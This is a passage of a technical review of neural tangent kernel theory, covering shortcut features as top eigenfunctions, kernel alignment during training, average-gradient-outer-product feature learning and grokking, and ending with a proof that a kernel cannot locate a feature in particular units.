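A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the right answer in the training set but not elsewhere. For example, if nearly all the waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water, a network can score well by using the background. Lim, Kim and Moon ask in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) whether shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

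To split a trained network's output into eigenfunction features, they use a formula from Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* For a lazy network that starts at zero and trains to convergence on labels y, the output is a sum of parts, one for each eigenvector v_i of the training set's kernel matrix:

f(x) = Σ_i f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (v_i·y / λ_i) Σ_j K(x, x_j) v_ij.

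Here v_ij is the entry of v_i for training input x_j. The sum over j extends the eigenvector v_i from the training inputs to any input x, and v_i·y measures how much of the label vector y lies along v_i.

The theory covers linear networks, whose NTK in the infinite-width limit is proportional to the dot product x·x′. The data come in Gaussian clusters. Cluster k holds a share π_k of the data and has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. With this kernel, every eigenfunction is a linear function x·v, and the integral equation reduces to finding the eigenvectors v of the matrix

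Σ_k π_k (σ_k² I + μ_k μ_kᵀ).

If the means are at right angles to one another, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, pointing along μ_k, with eigenvalue

λ_k = S + π_k |μ_k|², where S = Σ_k π_k σ_k².

When the means are of similar length, a larger cluster therefore has a larger eigenvalue, and a lazy network learns its direction sooner.

Lim and colleagues also calculated that larger clusters still get a stronger response after training, since the best linear fit to labels of +1 and −1 has an output of size 1 − S/λ_k at the centre of cluster k. This result does not require a lazy network, because it describes the best linear function however the network finds it.

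If two classes are equal in size and 95% of each has the shortcut, there are two common clusters, each with a share of 0.475, and two rare ones, each with a share of 0.025. With cluster means of length one and a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the common directions 4.6 times as fast as the rare ones. At convergence, the output has size 0.83 at the centre of a common cluster but only 0.20 at the centre of a rare one. Scatter within the clusters gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the network misclassifies 1.5% of the common inputs and 30% of the rare ones. With four equal clusters, the error would be about 6% in each. If the variance were 0.001, the outputs would all have size close to one and the imbalance would have almost no effect on the error.

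In this model, cluster size determines which direction the network learns first, but the damage after convergence also requires variance within the clusters. Lim and colleagues point out that some earlier analyses would have missed this effect because they assumed very small variances. They saw the same dependence on variance in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in the plane. The decision boundary tilted towards the large clusters when the variance was substantial, but cluster size had no effect on it when the variance was tiny.

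### Biased image datasets

For images, Lim and colleagues used five datasets with a built-in or natural bias:

- **Patched-MNIST:** the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. A small patch in the corner marks 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones.
- **Colored-MNIST:** the same task and the same 95%/5% split, with colour in place of the patch.
- **Waterbirds:** 95% of waterbirds are in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land.
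- **Dogs and Cats:** 95% of the cats are dark, but only 5% of the dogs.
- **CelebA:** the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and most of the blond people are women.

In all but CelebA, the test set is balanced, so the shortcut is useless there.

They measured two properties of a candidate labelling g, which assigns +1 or −1 to each image. Predictability is the average of g times the true label. Availability measures how easily the network can learn g:

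A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (|g|² |K|_F) = Σ_i (λ_i / √(Σ_j λ_j²)) (v_i·g / |g|)².

The right-hand side averages the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of g in each eigenvector, and divides by the overall size of the kernel matrix. Availability is therefore a form of target-kernel alignment. K is the empirical NTK on 500 random training images, recomputed as training proceeds, so availability does not test whether the kernel at initialization predicts the outcome.

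The network for Waterbirds and CelebA was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. On the Waterbirds test set, it correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water, but only 47% of those on land. It misclassified 24% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 0.6% of those on land. Lim and colleagues constructed a "shortcut label" by assigning each of these four groups the class that the network predicted for most of its images. Under this label, only waterbirds on water count as waterbirds. Under the corresponding label for CelebA, only blond women count as blond.

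The paper reports a predictability of 0.987 for these labels on Waterbirds and 0.991 on CelebA, compared with 1 for the true labels. These figures appear to be the fraction of images on which the two labels agree, because the paper reports 0.95 for 95% agreement, while its stated formula would give 0.90. The trained network's predictions matched the shortcut label on about 83% of Waterbirds test images and the true label on about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

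The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, over five runs. The MNIST rows are for a two-layer ReLU network. The last column gives results with an added penalty on large outputs.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0153 ± 0.045 | 0.0182 ± 0.0079 | 0.0182 ± 0.0064 |
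| CelebA | 0.0203 ± 0.0162 | 0.0258 ± 0.0086 | 0.0164 ± 0.0057 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.0977 ± 0.0129 | 0.0832 ± 0.0040 | 0.0728 ± 0.0220 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.0160 ± 0.0061 | 0.0121 ± 0.0048 | 0.0140 ± 0.0040 |

Every average is positive, as the theory predicts, but the ResNet-18 evidence is weak. The first Waterbirds average is much smaller than its spread of 0.045, unless that figure is a misprint for 0.0045. The two Waterbirds labels differ on about 1.3% of training images, which is six or seven images in a sample of 500. The shortcut label is also more lopsided than the true one, since it moves some waterbirds into the larger class, and a nearly constant label tends to have high availability whatever the background.

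Colored-MNIST avoids both problems. Its shortcut label is the colour, which splits the images about evenly. The gap is many times its spread under both cross-entropy and squared error. The network's predictions agreed with the colour more than with the true label only early in training. It later learned the digits as well and reached about 92% test accuracy, compared with over 98% for ordinary MNIST.

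In two further runs on Dogs and Cats, the label with the higher availability matched the feature the network relied on. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, and the colour-based label had the higher availability early and late in training. A pretrained ResNet-18, which had already seen dogs and cats in ImageNet, relied on the animals, and the true label had the higher availability. The starting weights therefore mattered as much as the bias in the data.

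The prediction failed in the other run. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained from scratch. The network first classified every image as a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images. It then came to rely on the background, and its test predictions ended up closer to the background label than to the true one, even though the background label had the lower availability throughout. When there are several shortcuts, measuring availability can fail to identify one that the network learns late.

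### Controlling the margin

A competing explanation is based on the loss function. With cross-entropy, a network can keep reducing its loss by making its outputs larger, and training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Puli and others argued in 2023 that this tendency causes shortcut learning. One remedy, called SD, keeps the outputs small by adding a penalty (c/2) f(x)² to the loss.

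Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks, a strong penalty leads to the same decision boundary as squared error. We can see why by expanding the cross-entropy loss for small outputs:

log(1 + exp(−y f)) + (c/2) f² ≈ log 2 − y f/2 + (c/2) f² = (c/2) (f − y/(2c))² + constant.

Minimizing this gives the least-squares fit to the labels, scaled down by 2c. The scaling does not affect the boundary. In the example above, the least-squares fit gave weak outputs for rare clusters, so the shortcut remains. If the original loss is already squared error, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, and the boundary does not move.

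In the experiment with four clusters in the plane, the boundary under cross-entropy did approach the squared-error boundary when c was 1. The ResNet-18 experiment used c = 0.1, a value the theorem doesn't cover, but test accuracies were about the same under all three losses. The preference for wide margins is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning, though it may still contribute.

The theory attributes a network's reliance on the background to the make-up of the training data, and it suggests that balancing the groups would reduce it. It doesn't identify which layers or units of ResNet-18 represent the background, or predict what would happen if someone removed them. A person also has to propose the shortcut, by supplying the label whose availability is measured.

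### Where a feature is in the image

Eigenfunctions can still be linked to places in an image. Each part f⁽ⁱ⁾ of the output is a function of the pixels, so one can compute its derivative with respect to each pixel and display the results as a saliency map. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect f⁽ⁱ⁾ most.

Tsilivis and Kempe first checked that such derivatives carry over from a kernel to real networks. They used the NTK to design adversarial perturbations, which are image changes that people don't notice but that make a classifier fail. This method requires only the architecture and training data, not the trained weights. They tested it on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate, which keeps the networks close to the lazy regime. The kernel's perturbations worked as well as those computed from the networks, and both eventually reduced accuracy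 on the perturbed images to 0%.

They then computed maps for seven kernels, for the task of telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For a picture of a car, the top five features looked similar under all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to track the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Features with large eigenvalues also tended to be robust, meaning they still predicted the class after an adversarial perturbation. Many features further down predicted the class on clean images but not on perturbed ones, and their maps looked like noise. A lazy network learns the top features first, which would explain why networks lose robustness as their accuracy improves. But keeping only the robust features did not give a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

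Lim and colleagues applied the same method to two-layer convolutional networks and linked the top features to shortcuts. The maps for large eigenvalues highlighted the patch in Patched-MNIST and the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, they highlighted the edges of the face or the background more than the hair. This evidence is more direct than the availability figures, but it consists of example images, and a person has to judge what each map shows.

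These maps show where features are in the input. The formula for f⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the kernel, the training inputs and the labels, and its derivative is taken with respect to the pixels, so no hidden unit appears in the calculation. Tsilivis and Kempe got similar maps from seven architectures, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the task, but also means that a map cannot locate a feature inside any one of those networks. They note that most work on robustness instead ties features to neurons' activations, usually in the last hidden layer. An interpretability researcher can use a bright patch on a map to choose which pixels to edit, but still has to find the units that respond to them.

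### Low-dimensional data

Some predictions fail before any network is involved. As described above, Tomasini and colleagues found that the theory gives the wrong learning curve for kernel regression without a ridge when data thin out at the boundary between two classes. They extended the result to d dimensions with scaling arguments, which they checked by simulation. If the density near the boundary is proportional to |x₁|^χ, where x₁ is the distance to it, the test error falls as a power of n with exponent

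(1 + χ)/(d + χ), while the theory predicts (1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ).

For χ = 1, the true and predicted exponents are 0.67 and 0.75 in two dimensions, and 0.182 and 0.183 in ten. The two formulas agree in every dimension when χ = 0, so the predictions fail only when there are few dimensions and the density thins out. The ridge needed to make the predictions accurate again shrinks as n^(−1/(d+χ)), so in one dimension with χ = 1, a hundred times as much data lowers it by a factor of ten.

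On CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, a model with d = 35 and χ = 1.5 matched the measured effect of the ridge. Without enough ridge, regressions trained on different samples still gave different predictions near the boundary, and a hundredfold increase in data only halved the difference. So the averaging assumption fails for real images too. This failure hardly affects the prediction for images because the two exponents are almost identical at d = 35, about 0.0685 and 0.0686. A good prediction on images is therefore weak evidence that the theory's assumptions hold for them.

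### Full networks against their linearizations

The most direct way to isolate the effect of a fixed kernel is to train the same network twice, once normally and once in a version whose kernel cannot change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, did this with linearized networks:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f₀(x).

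Here f₀ is the network at its initial parameters θ₀, and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient with respect to the parameters at θ₀. These gradients stay fixed during training, so f_lin keeps the empirical NTK it had at initialization.

They computed the eigenfunctions of that kernel on 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and replaced each image's original label with the sign of a chosen eigenfunction. Taking the sign leaves only about 60% of the label's power in that eigenfunction and spreads the rest over others. They trained a small fully connected network, the convolutional network LeNet, and ResNet-18 on these tasks.

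The kernel's ranking of the tasks by difficulty was correct. Validation accuracy fell as the eigenvalue got smaller, for both the linearized and the full networks. ResNet-18 also needed more steps to fit eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, and its weights moved further from their initial values. The ranking held with a different optimizer or with MNIST images.

But the kernel did not predict how well the full networks would do. On the CIFAR-10 eigenfunctions, the linearized networks were considerably more accurate than the full ones. On MNIST images, the curves for the full and linearized LeNet crossed at around the 500th eigenfunction, so neither network did better throughout.

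In another set of tasks, two classes differ along a single direction in pixel space. Some directions are easier than others for a convolutional network, whose NTK is not rotation-invariant. The initial kernel again correctly ranked the directions by difficulty, but this time the full convolutional networks were much more accurate than the linearized ones. When CIFAR-10's own labels were merged into two classes, some full networks were also more accurate than their linearizations, mostly on larger training sets. On smaller sets, the weights stayed closer to their initial values, where the linearization is a good approximation.

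The ranking holds for tasks within one network, but other figures from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that it can fail across networks. For the two-class CIFAR-10 task, they projected the labels onto the top 50 eigenvectors of each network's initial kernel. The projection had 26.0% of the length of the full label vector for the fully connected network, 25.8% for LeNet and 22.7% for ResNet-18. Their test accuracies were in the opposite order, at 67.6%, 75.0% and 81.4%. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and the projection ignores differences between the kernels' eigenvalues.

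In these experiments, the order of difficulty thus stays the same outside the lazy regime, as it did when Karkada and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on Hermite polynomials. The accuracy changes, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute to changes in the kernel during training.

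## When training changes the kernel

Another criticism of a fixed kernel is that it cannot learn features at all, as the Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related description of infinitely wide networks.) The post uses "feature learning" to mean that intermediate neurons come to represent things like curves, elements of grammar, or cats. In the infinite-width limit, what these neurons respond to does not change during training, so a car detector would have to exist among the random units from the start, which is extremely unlikely for anything that complex. Pretraining on one task should then be of little use for another, yet in practice it often helps a great deal.

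One commenter replied that interpretability research often finds features in linear combinations of activations, and that these combinations can change even if single units don't. This is partly right. In a one-hidden-layer network with 10,000 units, lazy training might change each activation by about 0.01. The output layer multiplies each change by a weight a_j/√m, which is also about 0.01 in size, and adds up the 10,000 products. The products all have the same sign, so the output changes by about 1. The activations therefore do change along the direction given by the output weights. Along a random direction of the same length, the changes mostly cancel and add up to only about 0.01. The post's author accepted that some directions change, but suspected that they all come from the gradient of the output in this way. In this network, the feature along the changed direction is the output itself,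 which hardly counts as a new intermediate feature.

The commenter also pointed out that pretraining gives a lazy network a different starting function for the next task, which affects the result wherever the new data don't determine the answer. The author called this the weakest possible kind of transfer. For example, if both tasks involve eyes, pretraining helps only if eyes correlate with the output in the same way in both, and it would hurt if the sign of the new target were flipped.

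The author then cited a comparison between trained networks and regression with the networks' empirical NTKs. Kernel regression was less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, and widening the networks closed only part of the gap. The commenter moved moderately towards the author's view.

The objection holds for a fixed kernel. However, Greg Yang has described another infinite-width limit, with different scaling, in which the hidden activations change during training, so infinite width alone does not keep them fixed. In networks of ordinary width, the NTK usually changes too, and researchers can measure how.

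### How the kernel turns toward the target

Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, point out that spectral bias still holds for each small training step, with the kernel's current eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. The effect over the whole of training then depends on which way the eigenfunctions change.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked this out for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx. The target is s β·x, where β is a vector of length one and s is the strength of the signal. The data are whitened, meaning rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. If the weights start small, the output is near zero early in training, and gradient flow is approximately

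da/dt = s W β, dW/dt = s a βᵀ.

By the second equation, each unit's input weights grow along β and in no other direction. The NTK of this network is xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|² x·x′. Once the growth has swamped the random starting weights, W is close to aβᵀ and the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = |a|² [(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′].

The target β·x now has twice the eigenvalue of any linear function at right angles to it. In a linear network with L layers of weights, it has L times the eigenvalue.

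This turn takes a time of about 1/s, however small the initial weights are. The loss starts to fall only after a time of order (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ² sets the variance of the initial weights. Take s = 1, σ² = 0.0001 and as many hidden units as inputs. By time 2, the early equations give the target direction an eigenvalue 1.93 times the average of the others, close to the final ratio of 2. But the output has reached only 0.3% of the target, and the loss has fallen by about half a percent. The output gets halfway to the target at around time 5. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel takes its final shape before the loss falls noticeably.

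After that, the kernel grows only in overall size. This affects the speed of learning but not the final function, so the trained network gives the same outputs as kernel regression with the final NTK. The learning-curve formulas still don't apply, because they assume a kernel chosen before seeing the labels, and this kernel depends on them. In the linear case, the alignment doesn't improve the result, because regression with the kernel from any point in training gives the same function.

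Nonlinear networks can gain more. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of 0s and 1s, and used the availability formula to measure the kernel's alignment with the true labels. Alignment levelled off at about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. On test images, regression with the final NTK closely matched the network's predictions, but regression with the initial NTK did not. They saw similar effects on whitened CIFAR-10 images, including in a residual network trained on 100 of them.

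Without whitening, the early growth is along Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the covariance of the data. If the data have variance 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and β lies midway between the axes, Σβ is about 39 degrees away from β. The weights have to turn back while the network fits the data, so the kernel is still changing shape when its shape affects the result. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final NTK matched a ReLU network less well, though still much better than the initial NTK did. The clean separation into two phases is a special case because it relies on whitening, which removes the differences in variance that largely determine which patterns in images have large eigenvalues.

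### Kernel changes in ordinary training

Baratin and colleagues observed the turn without whitening. In one task, they trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer to classify points in a square by whether they were inside a central disk covering half the area. They plotted the eigenfunctions of the network's NTK at several stages. After some training, the circular boundary appeared in the top eigenfunctions. The spectrum also became steeper, with the 20th eigenvalue falling from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2% in 2,000 steps.

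They then trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The kernel matrix for 100 images and ten outputs has 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted all its training images, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold, and the largest 40 made up over 70% of their sum. The effective rank, which equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, fell to less than a tenth of its initial value. LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, offer a possible reason for this concentration. They study a linear model that can transform its gradient features during training, and show that fitting it is equivalent to solving a regularized problem that favours approximately low-rank solutions.

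The kernel's alignment with the labels also rose. When Baratin and colleagues randomized many of the training labels, alignment before the network started to overfit was much higher on test images, whose labels were clean, than on training images. The kernel was therefore aligning more with the real classes than with the noise. Its effective rank rose again when overfitting began.

Another experiment used a mix of 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 1,000 harder examples, which were either digits with random labels or Japanese characters. Alignment increased faster on the ordinary digits and reached a higher value. A fixed kernel already favours some patterns over others, and these results suggest that a changing kernel further favours the patterns the network learns first.

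### Alignment layer by layer

The NTK sums over all parameters, but researchers can also compute a separate kernel for each layer. *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) analyzes the kernels of hidden layers. They trained 48 versions of a residual network with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, varying the optimizer, batch size, and use of skip connections and data augmentation. They kept the 36 whose training accuracy exceeded 95%. Test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%.

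Across these networks, alignment with the labels increased from the first layer to the last, while alignment with the raw images decreased. High alignment in the last layers did not guarantee good generalization. One network had nearly perfect alignment with the training labels in its last two layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. The average over all ten measured layers was a better guide, as these correlations with test accuracy show:

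| Where alignment was measured | Last layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Test images | 0.85 | 0.92 |

In the best network, the kernels of the last two layers shrank to about ten important eigenfunctions, the same as the number of classes, and these contained nearly all of the target. In the worst network, the last layer's top ten eigenfunctions came to contain the training labels, but its many other eigenvalues stayed large, and the layer before it barely improved.

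These are correlations across training recipes, and the recipe may explain part of them. Data augmentation alone had a correlation of 0.81 with test accuracy. Canatar and Pehlevan also note that the network's output does not come from regression on any one layer's kernel, so the learning-curve theory does not directly connect alignment to test error here. Still, the measurements indicate roughly where a feature is, because they show how far each layer has separated the classes, but they don't distinguish between the units in a layer.

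### What one gradient step does

These experiments show that kernels become more aligned with the target, but they don't provide a way to predict the new eigenfunctions. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, ICML 2026) derives them for a two-layer network after one large gradient step on its input weights. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is g(w*·x) plus noise, so apart from the noise it depends only on the input's component along w*. The numbers of examples and hidden units both grow in proportion to d.

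The step moves the weights of unit j by approximately a_j times a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y x is w* times the average slope of g. All units therefore move along nearly the same line, by different amounts and in both directions depending on a_j. Afterwards, the weights are spread out more along w* than along other directions, with a covariance proportional to

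Γ = A I + B w*w*ᵀ.

Lobo and colleagues prove that the new hidden-layer kernel is close to

k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^(1/2) x, Γ^(1/2) x′),

where k₀ is the kernel before the step. Training has the same effect on the kernel as stretching the inputs along w*. For example, if A = 1 and B = 3, it doubles every input's component along w* and leaves the rest alone.

For ReLU units, every linear function of the input starts with an eigenvalue of 1/(4d). The step raises the eigenvalue of w*·x to (A + B)/(4d), and that of linear functions orthogonal to it becomes A/(4d). With A = 1 and B = 3, the useful linear function, w*·x, has four times the eigenvalue of the others. The top eigenfunction, which was the length of the input and so did not depend on direction, gains a small quadratic term that is largest for inputs pointing along w* or directly away from it. The eigenvalues still decay at the same rate,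 so the step changes a few leading eigenfunctions rather than making the kernel better at everything.

The proof requires the average slope of g to be nonzero. If g(z) = z² − 1, then y x averages to zero, so the first step gets no signal from this average. The theorem also covers only one step of training. In an experiment in 300 dimensions, a trained network with 400 units approached the test error of the stretched kernel as the number of examples grew. The kernel had the advantage of using the true w*, which the network had to learn. The experiment's target, 2t² + 3t + 4 sin(2t), is unbounded, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment suggests that the result holds somewhat more widely.

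### What a fixed kernel costs

Addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, shows how much extra data a fixed kernel can need. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this task using two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. In the regression version, the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the target is p if a + b equals c modulo p, and 0 otherwise. The input encodes each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't show that 3 comes after 2. Early in training, the network behaves like a kernel that treats all symbols alike, so consistently relabelling the numbers does not change how hard the task is for the kernel.

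Together with the learnability budget, this symmetry gives a bound, as it did for parity. Once its average is subtracted, the target averages to zero over any one of the three numbers when the other two are fixed. Functions with this property form a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions, and because of the symmetry they all have the same eigenvalue. With n examples, the learnability of each is therefore at most n/(p − 1)³. For p = 61, reducing the squared error to a quarter of the error from always predicting the average takes at least 108,000 of the 226,981 possible triples.

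Mohamadi and colleagues prove a more general bound for any kernel method with this symmetry. If the number of examples is below a certain constant fraction of p³, the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. Outside the kernel regime, about p² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a network that fits the training data and keeps its largest weight about as small as possible. They also analyse a classification version, in which the network receives a and b and must choose c.

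| Version | Possible examples | Needed with a symmetric fixed kernel | Sufficient outside the kernel regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | order p³ | about p² |
| Classification | p² | order p² | about p^(5/3) |

The regression result is more convincing because the two bounds in the classification row measure different kinds of error. The lower bound is on squared error, while the upper bound is on classification errors, and a network can have a large squared error while classifying every input correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a lower bound on classification errors as an open problem.

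The paper's experiments connect the bounds to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples but starts to generalize only much later. In two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, the NTK hardly changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed drastically as test accuracy rose. This is the reverse of silent alignment, where the kernel changes direction before the loss falls. The size of the initial weights probably accounts for the difference. A network with ordinary initial weights can fit the data with nearly its initial kernel. A network with tiny weights must first grow them, and its kernel changes direction as they grow. Consistent with this, shrinking the initial weights reduced the delay between fitting and generalizing, and could eliminate it, although training became slower.

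### Feature learning without hidden units

If changing the kernel is what matters, it should be possible to do so without a network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, do this with the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

These gradients are with respect to the input, not the parameters as in the NTK. For images, each diagonal entry of M gives the average squared effect of one pixel on the output. If f depends only on w·x, every gradient points along w and M is a multiple of wwᵀ.

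They call their algorithm a Recursive Feature Machine. It starts with M equal to the identity matrix and repeats two steps:

1. Fit the training data by kernel regression with K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ |x − z|_M), where |x − z|_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
2. Replace M with the AGOP of the fitted function.

Distances along directions that affect the output grow relative to distances along other directions, so the next regression is more sensitive to the directions that matter. This stretches the inputs much as the gradient step analysed by Lobo and colleagues does. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) gives conditions under which one round is enough to find the relevant directions. The first regression captures mainly the simple, low-degree part of the target, but its gradients can be used to identify the directions that the whole target depends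 on.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that neural networks learn features in a similar way. They hypothesize that, in each layer of a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. They proved this only in special cases, such as a single training example with first-layer weights that start at zero. In five-hidden-layer networks trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on four CelebA tasks, it was at least 0.97.

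The AGOP can also expose a shortcut. A network trained to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs was 90.8% accurate, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. Unlike measuring availability, inspecting the AGOP didn't require guessing the shortcut first.

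The Recursive Feature Machine averaged 85.4% accuracy on the 121 datasets. The same kernel with M fixed averaged 83.8%, so feature learning added only 1.6 points. Regression with the NTK averaged 82.7%, and neural networks averaged 79.4%.

The gain is much larger on modular arithmetic. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) ran the algorithm with p = 61. Every round fitted the training data exactly, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising rapidly to 100%. M changed steadily even while test accuracy was flat. For addition, it developed blocks with constant diagonals, in which the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference modulo p. The kernel then reflected the numbers' arrangement in a ring, rather than treating them as arbitrary symbols. The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues does not apply here because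 it covers only kernels chosen before seeing the data. Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that kernels with this structure carry out the same Fourier-based calculation other researchers have found in trained networks.

Grokking therefore doesn't require hidden units or gradient descent, and seeing it in a network is not by itself evidence that particular neurons have formed. The eigenvectors of M depend on what the inputs are. If the inputs are pixels, the eigenvectors are patterns of pixels. If the inputs are a layer's activations, they are directions in that layer, but the experimenter chooses the layer. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the method to find concept vectors in language models.

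An adapted kernel can correctly describe aspects of what a network has learned that the initial kernel gets wrong, but it is still a function of pairs of inputs. In the linear network of Atanasov and colleagues, hidden unit j has activation a_j (β·x) after training, so the numbers a_j determine which units carry the learned feature. The final kernel depends on these numbers only through the sum of their squares, |a|². For a given sum, it is the same whether one unit carries the whole feature or a thousand units share it.

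## Proof: why a kernel does not determine where a feature is

In nonlinear networks, too, the kernel does not determine how many units share a feature, because many different sets of gradients or activations have the same inner products and hence the same kernel.

### Rotating the gradients

Recall that the Jacobian J has one row per input and one column per parameter, and that the NTK matrix is K = JJᵀ. Like any matrix, J has a singular value decomposition,

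J = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of U are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the columns of V. S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers s_i, the singular values. Multiplying out gives

K = U S Vᵀ V S Uᵀ = U S² Uᵀ,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. Each column u_i of U is therefore an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalue λ_i = s_i². It has one entry per input, so it is a pattern over inputs. Each column v_i of V has one entry per parameter, so it is a pattern over parameters.

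If the parameters move a small distance ε in the direction v_i, the outputs change by about ε s_i u_i. The parameters with large entries in v_i are the ones to adjust to change the output along eigenfunction i, so v_i is a natural answer to where that eigenfunction is. Baratin and colleagues moved the parameters of VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, after ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Moving them along the top few v_i changed the outputs, but moving them in most other directions had almost no effect.

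Now take any orthogonal matrix Q with one row and one column per parameter, meaning a matrix with QQᵀ = I. Such a matrix rotates parameter space, possibly with a reflection. Replacing J by JQ gives the kernel

(JQ)(JQ)ᵀ = J Q Qᵀ Jᵀ = J Jᵀ,

which is the same as before. U and S also stay the same, but V becomes QᵀV. A suitable Q can turn v_i into any other vector of length one. It could have all its weight on a single parameter in the first layer, or equal weight on a billion parameters throughout the network, and the kernel would be no different. Anyone who has J can calculate v_i as Jᵀu_i/s_i, but K alone is not enough.

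JQ need not be the Jacobian of any actual network, but the ambiguity also occurs between real networks. The network f(x) = a w x has one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Its derivatives are w x with respect to a and a x with respect to w, so its NTK is (a² + w²) x x′. With a = 2 and w = 1/2, it computes f(x) = x and has the NTK 4.25 x x′. Swapping the two values changes neither the function nor the NTK, but the gradient for w accounts for 94% of the kernel when a = 2 and only 6% when a = 1/2. Further training would not reveal this difference between the two networks, because their outputs would keep changing in the same way.

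*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) works out a larger case, in which the NTK's terms for two layers have the same eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is then proportional to the sum of two squared singular values, one from each layer's weights. The eigenvalue is the same whether the first layer's squared singular value is 4 and the second's is 1, or the reverse.

### Rotating the activations

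The same argument works for a hidden layer. The activations form a matrix H with one row per input and one column per unit, so column j is the tuning of unit j on the data. The hidden-layer kernel is HHᵀ, apart from the factor 1/m. In the decomposition H = USVᵀ, the columns of V are now directions in the layer's activation space, where interpretability researchers look for features. Replacing H by HQ changes these directions but not the kernel.

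A linear readout also learns the same function from the original activations H and the rotated activations HQ. Applying weights w to H gives the same output as applying Qᵀw to HQ, since HQQᵀw = Hw, and the two weight vectors have the same norm. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) shows that the readout's predictions depend on the activations only through the kernel, and illustrates this with rotated recordings from mouse visual cortex.

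They also use the argument in reverse, to construct a code (a set of tunings) from a kernel. They start with a kernel for angles, exp(0.25 cos(θ − θ′)), and compute its eigenfunctions on a grid of 120 angles. They multiply each eigenfunction by the square root of its eigenvalue and mix the results with a random orthogonal matrix. Each random matrix gives a different set of units, but every set has the original kernel.

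### Permuting units and changing their tuning

Some orthogonal matrices only permute the units. Swapping units 3 and 8, along with their weights, changes only their numbers. Losing the numbering does no harm because it is arbitrary. A claim such as "this layer has a unit that responds to curves" remains true under any permutation.

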